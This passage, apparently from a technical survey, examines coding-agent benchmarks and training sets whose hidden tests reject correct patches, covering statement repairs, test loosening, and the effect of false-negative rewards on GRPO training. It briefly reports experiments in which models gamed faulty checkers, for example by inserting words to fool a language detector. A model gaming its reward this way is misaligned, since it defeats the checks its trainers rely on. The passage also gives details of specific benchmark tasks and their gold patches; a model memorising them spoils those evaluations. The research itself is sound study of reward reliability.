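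When Scale Labs tested the models without the two additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Scale Labs attributes the drop to false negatives, and many of the failed patches probably were correct fixes with the wrong names. But the additions also explain what to build and where to put it, so some of the patches written without them may have been wrong. Separating the two causes would require judging those patches individually.

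Even with these additions, OpenAI estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of the tasks were broken. A written requirement can omit a detail, but it can also mislead the solver. One task from vuls, a scanner for known vulnerabilities in installed software, requires the agent to list the applications on a Mac. The instructions were to keep application names exactly as the system returns them, apart from trimming spaces. For an application whose name can't be read, agents used the name of its folder, `Sample.app`. The test checks for `Sample`, because the gold patch removes the `.app` ending.

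### Two revisions of SWE-Bench Pro

Researchers released two revised versions of the benchmark in autumn 2026. SWE-Bench Pro Verified revised 102 of 119 tasks with publicly reported problems. According to Aggarwal and Hu, 75 of those revisions dealt with overly narrow tests. Its builders checked the revisions by having models attempt the tasks.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 public tasks, repairing 391 and discarding 89, which left 642. Their engineers followed the rule that if the gold patch adds a behaviour that a hidden test checks, the instructions must state that behaviour but not how the patch implements it. They didn't change tests to match the instructions, or correct instructions to match a faulty test.

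In 119 tasks, the main repair was to add to the instructions something the tests already required, usually an exact value, a string, an order or a function's signature. For the vuls task, the new instructions say to use the folder's name without its extension. No system had solved the original task, but all five that tried the new version solved it. Dan and colleagues discarded another 22 tasks with unstated requirements, generally because the tests checked how the developers happened to write the fix.

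They also corrected instructions that revealed too much of the solution. In a task from the email program Tutanota, the original instructions specified which block of error-handling code to change inside the function `decrypt`. The revised version describes which error the rest of the application should receive when decryption fails. This is a useful way to write requirements because the solver learns what the tests will check without being shown which code to change.

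Dan and colleagues checked a revision by giving the new instructions to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch. They kept the revision only if the engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. A pass is good evidence that the instructions contain enough information, but it doesn't show that every reasonable solution would pass, because the engineer may have happened to make the same choice as the developers. Their finding that at least one leading model solves each of the 642 remaining tasks has the same limitation, and those models may also remember some of the fixes.

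Reviewers shouldn't rely on automated audits alone to find unstated requirements. Of the 119 repairs for such requirements, only 25 came from problems the audits had flagged, and the other 94 came from a final review of the whole set.

Some correct patches fail because of the grading program, so changing the statement won't help. One task from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, requires a change to its settings. A correct patch also updates a sample settings file, but the hidden test changes edit the same file. The old grading program couldn't apply those changes on top of the agent's, so the patch failed. Dan and colleagues fixed this by restoring the affected files before applying the test changes. The fault had affected 44 runs by two models.

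The share of tasks that a builder can save by repairing the statement varies widely:

| Audit | Statements repaired | Tasks removed | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, SWE-Gym | 184 | about 900 | 17% |
| Liu and colleagues, three training sets | 1,233 | 3,143 | 28% |
| Dan and colleagues, SWE-Bench Pro | 119 | 22 | 84% |

The rows cover tasks with a false-negative verdict (Zhang and colleagues), over-restrictive tests and incomplete issues (Liu and colleagues), and unstated requirements (Dan and colleagues). Dan and colleagues' figure is high partly because SWE-Bench Pro's tasks already had interface lists, so most of the remaining gaps were small. Someone who starts from ordinary GitHub issues can expect to save a minority of the affected tasks.

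### Loosening the tests

To check their flags on SWE-bench Verified, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests. They gave it the task statement, tests, gold patch and the judges' explanations of what was wrong, and told it to loosen only the requirements that the statement leaves open. For example, it could replace a check for an exact message with a check for the type of error, or compare two lists without regard to order. It could not add, rename or delete tests.

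They accepted a loosened version only if it met three conditions:

- at least one fail-to-pass test still fails on the original code;
- the gold patch passes all the tests;
- patches that passed the original tests still pass.

Claude produced valid changes for 93 of the 108 flagged tasks that had suitable failed patches, 92 of them on the first try. It left the other 15 unchanged because it classified their tests as matching the statement. The changes were small, with a median of 11 lines, and all the model calls cost about $7 in total.

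The looser tests accepted 61% of the 2,186 failed patches, compared with 29% on the 79 control tasks, which neither judge had flagged. For the control tasks, Claude was told that reviewers had found the tests fair, but it still had to loosen the requirement that a different correct fix was most likely to miss.

The difference of 32 percentage points has a wide 95% interval, from 14 to 50. Claude also made larger changes to the flagged tests than to the control tests, which might explain part of the difference. But among the flagged tasks, larger changes didn't let more patches through. The share let through was 77% for changes of up to five lines and 66% for changes of 16 lines or more.

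In another comparison, Claude received no explanations from the judges and could decline any task. It declined all 79 control tasks and loosened 82 of the 108 flagged tasks, after which 49% of the failed patches passed. Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the two judges and may have repeated its own judgments, which weakens this evidence.

Because some of the newly accepted patches may be wrong, Aggarwal and Hu treat the gains as an upper limit on how much over-specified tests had lowered the agents' scores. The true effect could still exceed that limit, because the 61% counts every patch for the 15 declined tasks as a failure, and some of those patches may have been correct.

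Their new test for pylint-4661 shows how loosening can go too far. According to the issue, pylint should store its data under `~/.local/share`, but the original test requires the cache directory. The loosened test accepts any absolute path that includes pylint's name, except the old location or a path directly in the user's home directory. All 30 failed patches then passed, including one that uses the location in the issue. But a patch that stores the data in `/tmp/pylint` would also pass, and nothing in the issue supports that choice. A tighter test could accept only the location in the issue and the one in the gold patch.

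The original test for django-11790 checks that the form stores the integer 255. The loosened test is better because it checks that the HTML contains `maxlength="255"`, which is what the issue requires. Aggarwal and Hu re-ran 23 failed patches, and 22 passed the loosened test.

The three conditions for a valid change would not catch the mistake in the pylint test, because the only wrong code they involve is the unfixed code. Before using a loosened test as a reward, a builder should also run it on some plausible wrong patches, like those that Liu and colleagues' agent writes, and check that they still fail.

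### From a flagged task to a remedy

The following procedure combines these approaches, starting with a task that has a suspicious test and a witness patch that the test rejects. Removing the task is reasonable whenever a step takes too many resources and other tasks are available, since Zhang and colleagues leave open whether repairing tasks works better than removing them.

1. Find out why the witness failed. If the cause is a missing package or a test file that the grading program couldn't apply, fix the grading program and run the witness again.
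2. Check the gold patch against the issue. If it doesn't solve the reported problem, remove the task.
3. Look for contradictions between the statement and the tests. If the statement is wrong, correct it, because adding a second, conflicting instruction would only confuse the solver. If the test is wrong, go to step 5.
4. Write down the missing requirement in a sentence or two. If it describes behaviour or a public interface and doesn't reveal the solution, add it to the statement.
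5. Otherwise, see whether the test could check the same behaviour from the user's side. In walinuxagent-951, for instance, it could run `waagent -help` and look for the missing option in the output. This would accept both the gold patch and the witness.
6. If no such test is practical, remove the task. Tests that check calls to a mock will often end up here.

After a repair, several checks need to be run again:

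| Check | After statement repair | After loosening |
|---|---|---|
| Original code and gold patch | The original code fails and the gold patch passes | The same |
| Witness patch | A version that follows the new requirement passes | The original version passes |
| Earlier successful patches | They still pass, and they also satisfy the new requirement | They still pass |
| Plausible wrong patches | They fail | They fail, especially those that are wrong in the part that changed |
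| Leaks | Someone compares the new text with the gold patch | Not needed if the statement is unchanged |
| Fresh attempt without the tests or gold patch | It doesn't fail because of another unstated detail | The same |
| Remaining assertions | The audit finds no other unfair requirement | The same |

The builder should also measure the pass rate again, since a repaired task may now be too easy to be useful. Zhang and colleagues excluded 11 of the 512 original tasks in one of their training sets from the audited set because those tasks rose to eight passes out of eight after repair.

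## What false negatives do to training

Repairing or removing unfair tests takes work, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm they do in training. The effect of a zero reward for a correct attempt depends on the rewards for the other attempts at the same task, so it doesn't always change the model.

### When a wrong reward changes the model

Many coding agents learn through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant of it. One step works roughly as follows.

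1. The model attempts a task several times, often eight. These attempts form a group.
2. The hidden tests give each attempt a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. It changes the model's weights so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and attempts with a negative one become less likely. A larger advantage means a stronger push.

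For attempt i in a group of G attempts, the advantage is

A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G).

The original GRPO also divides this by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves the division out, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards. Zhang and colleagues trained with Dr. GRPO, so the formula above fits their runs.

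If all eight attempts get the same reward, each reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The rewards then supply no gradient, so the algorithm can't use them to determine which way to change the weights.

The issue in pandas-53409, a task from the data-analysis library pandas, is a request to deprecate passing JSON text directly to the function `read_json`, in favor of wrapping it in a `StringIO` object. The issue doesn't specify the warning's wording, but the hidden test requires the developers' exact text. In one group of eight attempts from Zhang and colleagues' training runs, every attempt adds a warning. Two reproduce the developers' text, probably from memory, and pass. Four fail only the warning test, and the last two fail for other reasons.

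The average reward is 2/8, or 0.25. If the four attempts counted as correct, it would be 6/8, or 0.75.

| Attempts | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if the four counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 with the developers' wording | 1 | +0.75 | +0.25 |
| 4 that fail only the warning test | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| 2 that fail for other reasons | 0 | −0.25 | −0.75 |

The error changes all eight advantages. The algorithm makes four reasonable fixes less likely, reinforces the two that match the expected wording three times as strongly as it should, and penalizes the two incorrect attempts only a third as much as it should.

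An attempt's advantage applies to everything the model did in that attempt, including the steps it got right. All six good attempts presumably found the right function and added a warning there. The sum of their advantages shows roughly how strongly the algorithm reinforces what they have in common. That sum would be 6 × 0.25 = 1.5 with correct rewards, but it is 2 × 0.75 − 4 × 0.25 = 0.5 with the actual rewards. The model still learns something about fixing the issue, but more slowly, and it also learns the wording.

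The model attempted this task 48 times, in six groups from two training runs. Eight attempts earned a reward, and 15 others failed only the warning test. When Zhang and colleagues removed the check on the message, 11 of those 15 passed. The other four still failed, so some of the rejected patches may also have had a real fault.

In moto-5137, a task from the library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, the unfair test mostly wastes computing time. The issue is a request for `list_accounts_for_parent` to return long results in pages. The unfair test requires the same of `list_organizational_units_for_parent`, which the issue never mentions. Of 40 attempts in five groups, 30 correctly make the requested change and fail only that test.

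Four of the five groups have no successful attempt, so the model learns nothing from their 32 attempts. In the fifth group, one attempt also changes the second function and passes. Its advantage is +0.875, while the other seven get −0.125 each. So all the model can learn from this task is to do more than the issue asks.

The original GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives such rare successes even more weight. This would raise the advantage of the single successful moto attempt from 0.875 to about 2.6, and that of the two successful pandas attempts from 0.75 to about 1.7. Over-specified tests often pass only a few attempts, by luck, so they are a slightly bigger concern for builders who use the original GRPO.

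### Where the errors are

To see how often each situation arises, Zhang and colleagues traced the unfair tests through three training runs on 512 SWE-Gym tasks with their original statements and tests. Before training, their model, Qwen3.5-9B, attempted each task eight times, and they left out the tasks it always solved. Of the 512 that remained, it never solved 77 and solved the other 435 between one and seven times.

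The table counts a task as flawed if the audit found that its tests reject correct fixes and no statement repair succeeded.

| | Never solved | Sometimes solved |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 77 | 435 |
| Flawed tasks | 57 (74%) | 85 (20%) |
| Flawed tasks as a share of all 512 | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Gradient-carrying groups that flawed tasks supply | 21 of 2,365 (0.9%) | 461 of 2,365 (19.5%) |

So when this model never solves a task, the usual reason is an unfair test rather than a hard problem. The judges in the audit never saw the pass rates. The pattern also holds among only the verdicts that both model families confirmed, where the shares are 68% and 13%, and under the labels that Wang and colleagues' human annotators gave to a larger pool of SWE-Gym tasks, where they are 61% and 21%.

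Among tasks with a single fail-to-pass test, 62% of the never-solved ones are flawed, compared with 12% of the others. The number of tests alone therefore doesn't explain why never-solved tasks are more often flawed, although tasks with more tests have more chances to contain an unfair one and may also be harder.

Giving the model more attempts separates hard tasks from unfair ones a little better. In the larger pool, each never-solved task got 16 more attempts with a larger budget. Of the tasks that stayed unsolved, 79% were flawed, compared with 34% of those the model now solved at least once. A stronger model might show a sharper contrast, since it would solve more of the hard tasks but still couldn't guess an arbitrary name unless it had memorized the fix.

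*The Verification Horizon* reports a similar pattern from another team, using a different model and task collection. The Qwen team sorted SWE-rebench tasks by how often an internal Qwen3-Turbo model solved them. Low-quality tasks made up a much larger share of the never-solved group than of the groups with high pass rates. This supports the pattern but doesn't give a rate for false negatives, because "low quality" includes unclear statements and tests that are too lenient.

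Attempts at the never-solved flawed tasks rarely earn a reward, even during training. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, only 0.8% did, compared with 7.6% of attempts at the never-solved tasks in a separate, audited training set. Flawed tasks still use a lot of computing time. About a fifth of all groups in the runs had only zero rewards, and 69% of those groups came from flawed tasks. These flawed-task groups contained about 4,400 of the 30,720 attempts, or one in seven.

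The flawed tasks that the model sometimes solves matter more for what it learns, because they supply almost a fifth of the groups that change it. This doesn't mean that a fifth of the gradient is wrong, because the failed attempts in a group may all be bad patches even when the task is flawed.

Zhang and colleagues checked this by removing the suspicious assertions and rerunning the failed patches. They could remove the assertions cleanly for 20 of the 85 sometimes-solved flawed tasks. On those 20 tasks, 153 of 515 failed attempts (30%) then passed, and 26 of the 49 gradient-carrying groups contained at least one such attempt. If the other tasks behave similarly, about 10% of all gradient-carrying groups contain an attempt that failed only because of a suspicious assertion. This estimate is rough because removing an assertion can let a wrong patch pass, and tasks whose assertions are hard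 to remove may differ from the 20 tested.

### Why filtering by pass rate misses the harmful errors

Many training recipes drop tasks that the model never solves. Others, such as the GRPO variant DAPO, skip any group of attempts whose rewards are all equal. These filters use pass/fail results without checking the tests.

Retiring tasks that the model repeatedly fails is a sensible way to save computing time. When Liu and colleagues began training on R2E-Gym, 35% of attempts fell in groups where all eight attempts failed, and another 17% in groups where all eight passed. Their recipe retires a task after three all-fail groups in a row. Their model averaged 53.2% on SWE-bench Verified with this rule and 53.9% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs, as expected if the retired tasks rarely supply any gradient.

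The same fact makes the filter a poor remedy for false negatives. Dropping the never-solved tasks from Zhang and colleagues' set would remove 57 of the 142 flawed tasks (40%), but only 21 of the 482 gradient-carrying groups that come from flawed tasks (4%). The pandas task would stay, because the base model solves it in two of eight attempts, which makes it look like an ideal training task, difficult but achievable.

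Zhang and colleagues also trained on a filtered set, which replaced the 77 never-solved tasks with others that were sometimes solved. Of its 512 tasks, 97 were flawed, and these supplied 19.9% of the groups that carried gradient. That share was almost the same as before filtering, but more groups carried gradient overall, so the number from flawed tasks rose from 482 to about 540.

The filter also drops some good tasks. The audit found no reason to remove 15 of the 77 never-solved tasks. Hard tasks with fair tests are valuable because the model may learn to solve them later.

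A builder could instead look for suspicious tests in the training records. If several attempts in a group pass and several others fail on the same single line, someone should read that line. In the pandas task, 15 attempts pointed to the same test. The method will also flag fair requirements that the model often misses, so it can only select tests for review. It requires the result of every test for every attempt, which Zhang and colleagues have for only two of their three runs on the original tasks.

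### Training on audited tasks

The most direct evidence that unfair tests lower a model's final ability comes from training on task sets with and without them. Zhang and colleagues drew a second set of 512 tasks from those that passed their audit and matched it to the original set for difficulty. The base model's pass rate was 49.8% on the audited set and 48.3% on the original. The two sets share 314 tasks.

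The team trained Qwen3.5-9B three times on each set, with different random seeds. Each run had 80 steps of 16 tasks, so the model saw each task two or three times. Every ten steps, the team tested the model on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and they kept the version that scored best. They tested it on 397 other Verified tasks and on 638 tasks from the revised SWE-Bench Pro. Neither benchmark shares a repository with the training tasks.

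| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro | Average gain over the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.2% | 53.8% | |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% | 1.4 points |
| Original tasks, never-solved ones replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% | 0.9 points |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% | 3.9 points |

Training on the audited tasks led to scores 2.4 points higher on Verified and 2.7 points higher on Pro than training on the original tasks. Training on the original tasks didn't improve the base model's score on Pro.

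With three runs per set, luck could still account for part of the difference. On each benchmark, the worst audited run scored below the best original run. Averaged over both benchmarks, the audited runs gained 5.1, 2.8 and 4.0 points, and the original runs gained 0.4, 2.3 and 1.5. If the two sets were equally good, all three audited runs would gain more than all three original runs one time in 20. A standard 95% interval for the difference, based on these six numbers, extends from just above zero to about five points. The evidence that the audited set is better is therefore fairly convincing, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

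Replacing the never-solved tasks gave no such gain, even though it made the training set easier. The filtered runs scored 1.1 points above the originals on Verified and 2.1 points below them on Pro. One of the three filtered runs fell 5.7 points below the base model on Pro. Without that run, the filtered set's average gain would be 2.3 points, more than the originals' 1.4 but less than the 3.9 from auditing. So the filter might help slightly, but these runs give no reason to use it in place of an audit.

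Models trained on the three sets performed about equally well for the first 40 steps. On the 100 tasks used to choose a checkpoint, the model trained on the original tasks peaked at 52.5% after 30 steps, then fell to 48.0% by the end, barely above the base model's 46.8%. The model trained on the filtered set ended at 49.3%, and the one trained on the audited set at 53.0%. Keeping the best checkpoint from each run therefore helped the model trained on the original tasks, because it discarded the later steps, where that model did worst. Someone who trains for a fixed number of steps and uses the last checkpoint could lose more than 2 or 3 points.

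The comparison mostly measures the effect of removing false negatives. The audit removed 156 of the 198 original tasks missing from the audited set, and 142 of those 156 were flawed. Only 42 of the audited tasks have a repaired statement, so the result provides little evidence about whether repairing a task is better than replacing it.

The replacement could have helped in at least two ways. The audited set avoids most of the gradient that rewards unstated details. It also contains never-solved tasks that the model can learn to solve, and these supply 6.9% of its gradient-carrying groups, compared with 2.6% in the original set. Zhang and colleagues say their runs can't separate the two explanations. A set of audited tasks without any never-solved ones would help, because it could be compared with the filtered original set, which has none either.

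Their results also show why a builder shouldn't compare training sets by the reward that models earn on them. Ranked by average training reward, the filtered set would have come first at 60.6%, followed by the audited set at 57.8% and the originals at 52.1%.

### Comparisons that mix several defects

Liu and colleagues ran a larger comparison with a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B. They trained one copy on the 7,500 tasks that passed their audit, including those with a rewritten issue, and another on 7,500 tasks from the same three collections, most of which the audit had rejected. The copy trained on accepted tasks scored higher on SWE-bench Verified at all five points where they compared the two.

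But the rejected tasks had many different faults. If the team drew them at random within each collection, its published counts imply that about half had tests that were too loose and only about a quarter had over-restrictive tests. In others, the gold patch didn't fully fix the issue, or the tests checked something else. The two sets also weren't matched for difficulty.

Loose tests alone could explain much of the gap. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues trained one model with the original loose tests and another with strengthened tests, using the same 4,889 tasks. The model trained with strengthened tests reached 59.1% after 200 steps, while the model trained with the original tests did not exceed 55.5% in its first 350 steps. Most of Liu and colleagues' comparisons use a single run per set. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear effect when they strengthened the tests on 143 of their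 512 audited tasks, so the size of the effect may depend on how many tasks have loose tests.

One result suggests that some tests rejected correct fixes. After 250 steps, the model had solved 35% of the accepted tasks in all eight attempts of a group, but only 24% of the rejected tasks. Loose tests should make tasks easier to pass, as they did in the second experiment, so something else in the rejected set must have held the model back. Over-restrictive tests are a likely cause, along with tests that check the wrong thing.

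In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team reports gains on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro but not on SWE-bench Verified. These gains have a similar limitation, because the team's quality judge also removes vague problem statements and lenient tests, and the filter probably makes the training set easier.

Outside repository tasks, *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) compares training on filtered command-line tasks with training on 3,500 unfiltered ones chosen at random. Training on the filtered tasks gave clearly better average results over three seeds. Some of the unfiltered tasks had over-specified checks that rejected correct solutions, but others gave full reward to agents that found a leaked answer.

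A mathematics experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of false negatives. Gupta and Joshi report that Xu and colleagues trained a model with a checker that often rejected correct answers because of their notation or format. Repairing only those errors raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5. Auditing SWE-Gym produced a gain of about the same size, but the tasks are so different that this may be a coincidence. A better mathematics checker can treat 1/2 and 0.5 as equal, but no checker can make it possible to infer a developer's choice of error message from an issue that doesn't mention it.

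### Do false negatives only delay learning?

Research on noisy rewards might suggest that false negatives are fairly harmless. Suppose a checker accepts a share p of wrong attempts and rejects a share n of correct ones, at random. The expected difference in reward between a correct attempt and a wrong one then shrinks from 1 to

J = 1 − p − n.

If the tests accept 10% of wrong patches and reject 20% of correct ones, J is 0.7. The theory in *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) predicts that such errors slow learning but do not reverse it as long as J is above zero. In the paper's experiments, a small model learned to solve programming problems with some rewards deliberately falsified. According to Gupta and Joshi, the final score at J = 0.3 was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives, 14.6 when most were false positives, and 20.8 with correct rewards.

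Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found even milder effects on short Python exercises. They reversed all the rewards in 20% of groups, and the average score stayed within one point of normal training, though their uncertainty range allows for a loss of almost three. However, they chose new groups to corrupt each time the model returned to an exercise, and they say this doesn't represent a checker with a permanent blind spot. An over-specified test has such a blind spot because it rejects the same correct patch every time.

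*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) studied permanent errors by training models to add and subtract decimal numbers with a checker that rejected every correct answer with a certain feature. When the feature was a common piece of mathematical formatting, the models stopped using it and eventually did about as well as with a perfect checker. In a more extreme version, the checker rejected every answer in English. One model switched to Chinese, and the other learned to insert repeated words that kept the language detector from recognizing the English. Both then improved at arithmetic, but later than usual.

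False positives were much more harmful than false negatives in these experiments. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", one model's accuracy fell almost to zero.

Egashira and colleagues also note an exception for false negatives. If a checker rejects every answer in some area, the model gets no useful signal there and can't improve, however long it trains. The never-solved flawed tasks in SWE-Gym fit this exception well, since their reward stayed close to zero throughout training.

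The idea of a delay fits the sometimes-solved tasks less well. In the arithmetic experiments, the same feature caused the error on every problem, so a model that learned to avoid that feature no longer triggered the error. In a repository, each over-specified test has its own arbitrary requirement, so learning the wording of pandas' warning doesn't help with moto. A model that sees each task only two or three times also has little chance to learn that task's requirement. Any general habit it picks up, such as changing functions that the issue didn't mention, may be a bad one.

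The training curves also suggest that false negatives do more than delay learning. The model trained on the original SWE-Gym tasks got worse after 30 steps, whereas a delayed model would have lagged behind but kept improving. This isn't conclusive, because the runs were short and something other than false negatives could have caused the decline. False positives are a less likely cause, because about a quarter of the passing patches on the audited tasks were also wrong, and the score of the model trained on those tasks held up.

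Gupta and Joshi distinguish errors that a model can learn to trigger from errors tied to particular inputs. They find that the second kind either gradually reduces accuracy or does limited damage. Over-specified tests mostly cause the second kind, and a loss of 2 or 3 points is consistent with that finding. But the experiments that found only a delay used arithmetic problems, so longer training may not undo the effect of unfair tests.

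### Adding a learned reward model

Another possible remedy is to leave the tests alone and add a second opinion. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a language model to read a complete attempt and estimate how likely it is to have solved the task. Such a model is called a reward model. It doesn't run any tests, and its score s lies between 0 and 1. They combine it with the test result as follows:

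| Result of the attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| The tests pass | 1 + s |
| The attempt finishes, but the tests fail | s |
| The attempt doesn't finish | s − 0.5 |

This could reduce the error in the pandas group. Suppose the reward model gives 0.9 to the six reasonable patches and 0.2 to the other two. The rewards are then 1.9 for the two patches that pass, 0.9 for the four that fail only the warning test, and 0.2 for the two bad patches. Without variance scaling, the advantages are about +0.93, −0.08 and −0.78. The four rejected patches now have advantages close to zero, and the algorithm can distinguish them from the bad ones. They still rank below the patches with the developers' wording, because a patch that fails the tests can never get a higher reward than a patch that passes.

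A group in which every attempt fails the tests would also produce a gradient again. If the reward model scored six attempts at moto-5137 at 0.9 and two at 0.2, their advantages would be about +0.18 and −0.53 instead of zero. The drawback is that the reward model's scores alone would determine the gradient in such a group, even when all eight patches are wrong.

Shum and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model using rewards from tests alone, a reward model alone, or both combined. It solved 51.8% of SWE-bench Verified with tests alone and 54.8% with the combined reward. The combined reward also did best on four other benchmarks, beating tests alone by between 1.5 and 2.5 points. The reward model alone helped early in training but led to a weaker final result on Verified than the combined reward did.

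Shum and colleagues built two reward models that were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, but one gave scores that didn't match how often attempts passed. Training with that one became unstable and eventually collapsed. On SWE-bench Multilingual, training with a poorly calibrated reward model led to a score of 21.0%, compared with 33.3% for tests alone.

It isn't clear how much of the three-point gain comes from correcting false negatives. The combined reward also separates better attempts from worse ones when every attempt in a group passes or every one fails, which gives the algorithm more to learn from even if every test is fair. Shum and colleagues mention both noisy tests and the lack of detail in a pass-or-fail result.

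The reward model was also trained on results from the same kind of tests that it is meant to correct. Its training examples came from SWE-Gym, SWE-rebench, SWE-smith and R2E-Gym, and were labeled by whether they passed the fail-to-pass tests. Correct patches that failed these tests were therefore labeled as failures. The reward model may average out some of these errors, since it can't predict every arbitrary name or message from the task statement. But it could also learn to give higher scores to patches that look like the developers' own. The checks of its accuracy don't show how much either happens, because they compare its scores with the results of SWE-bench Verified's tests, which also have false negatives.

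A builder could test a reward model on witness patches that an audit has confirmed. A useful model should score them about as high as the gold patch and well above plausible wrong patches. A model that does this may be a helpful supplement for unaudited tasks, but one that gives the witness patches low scores will repeat the tests' errors.
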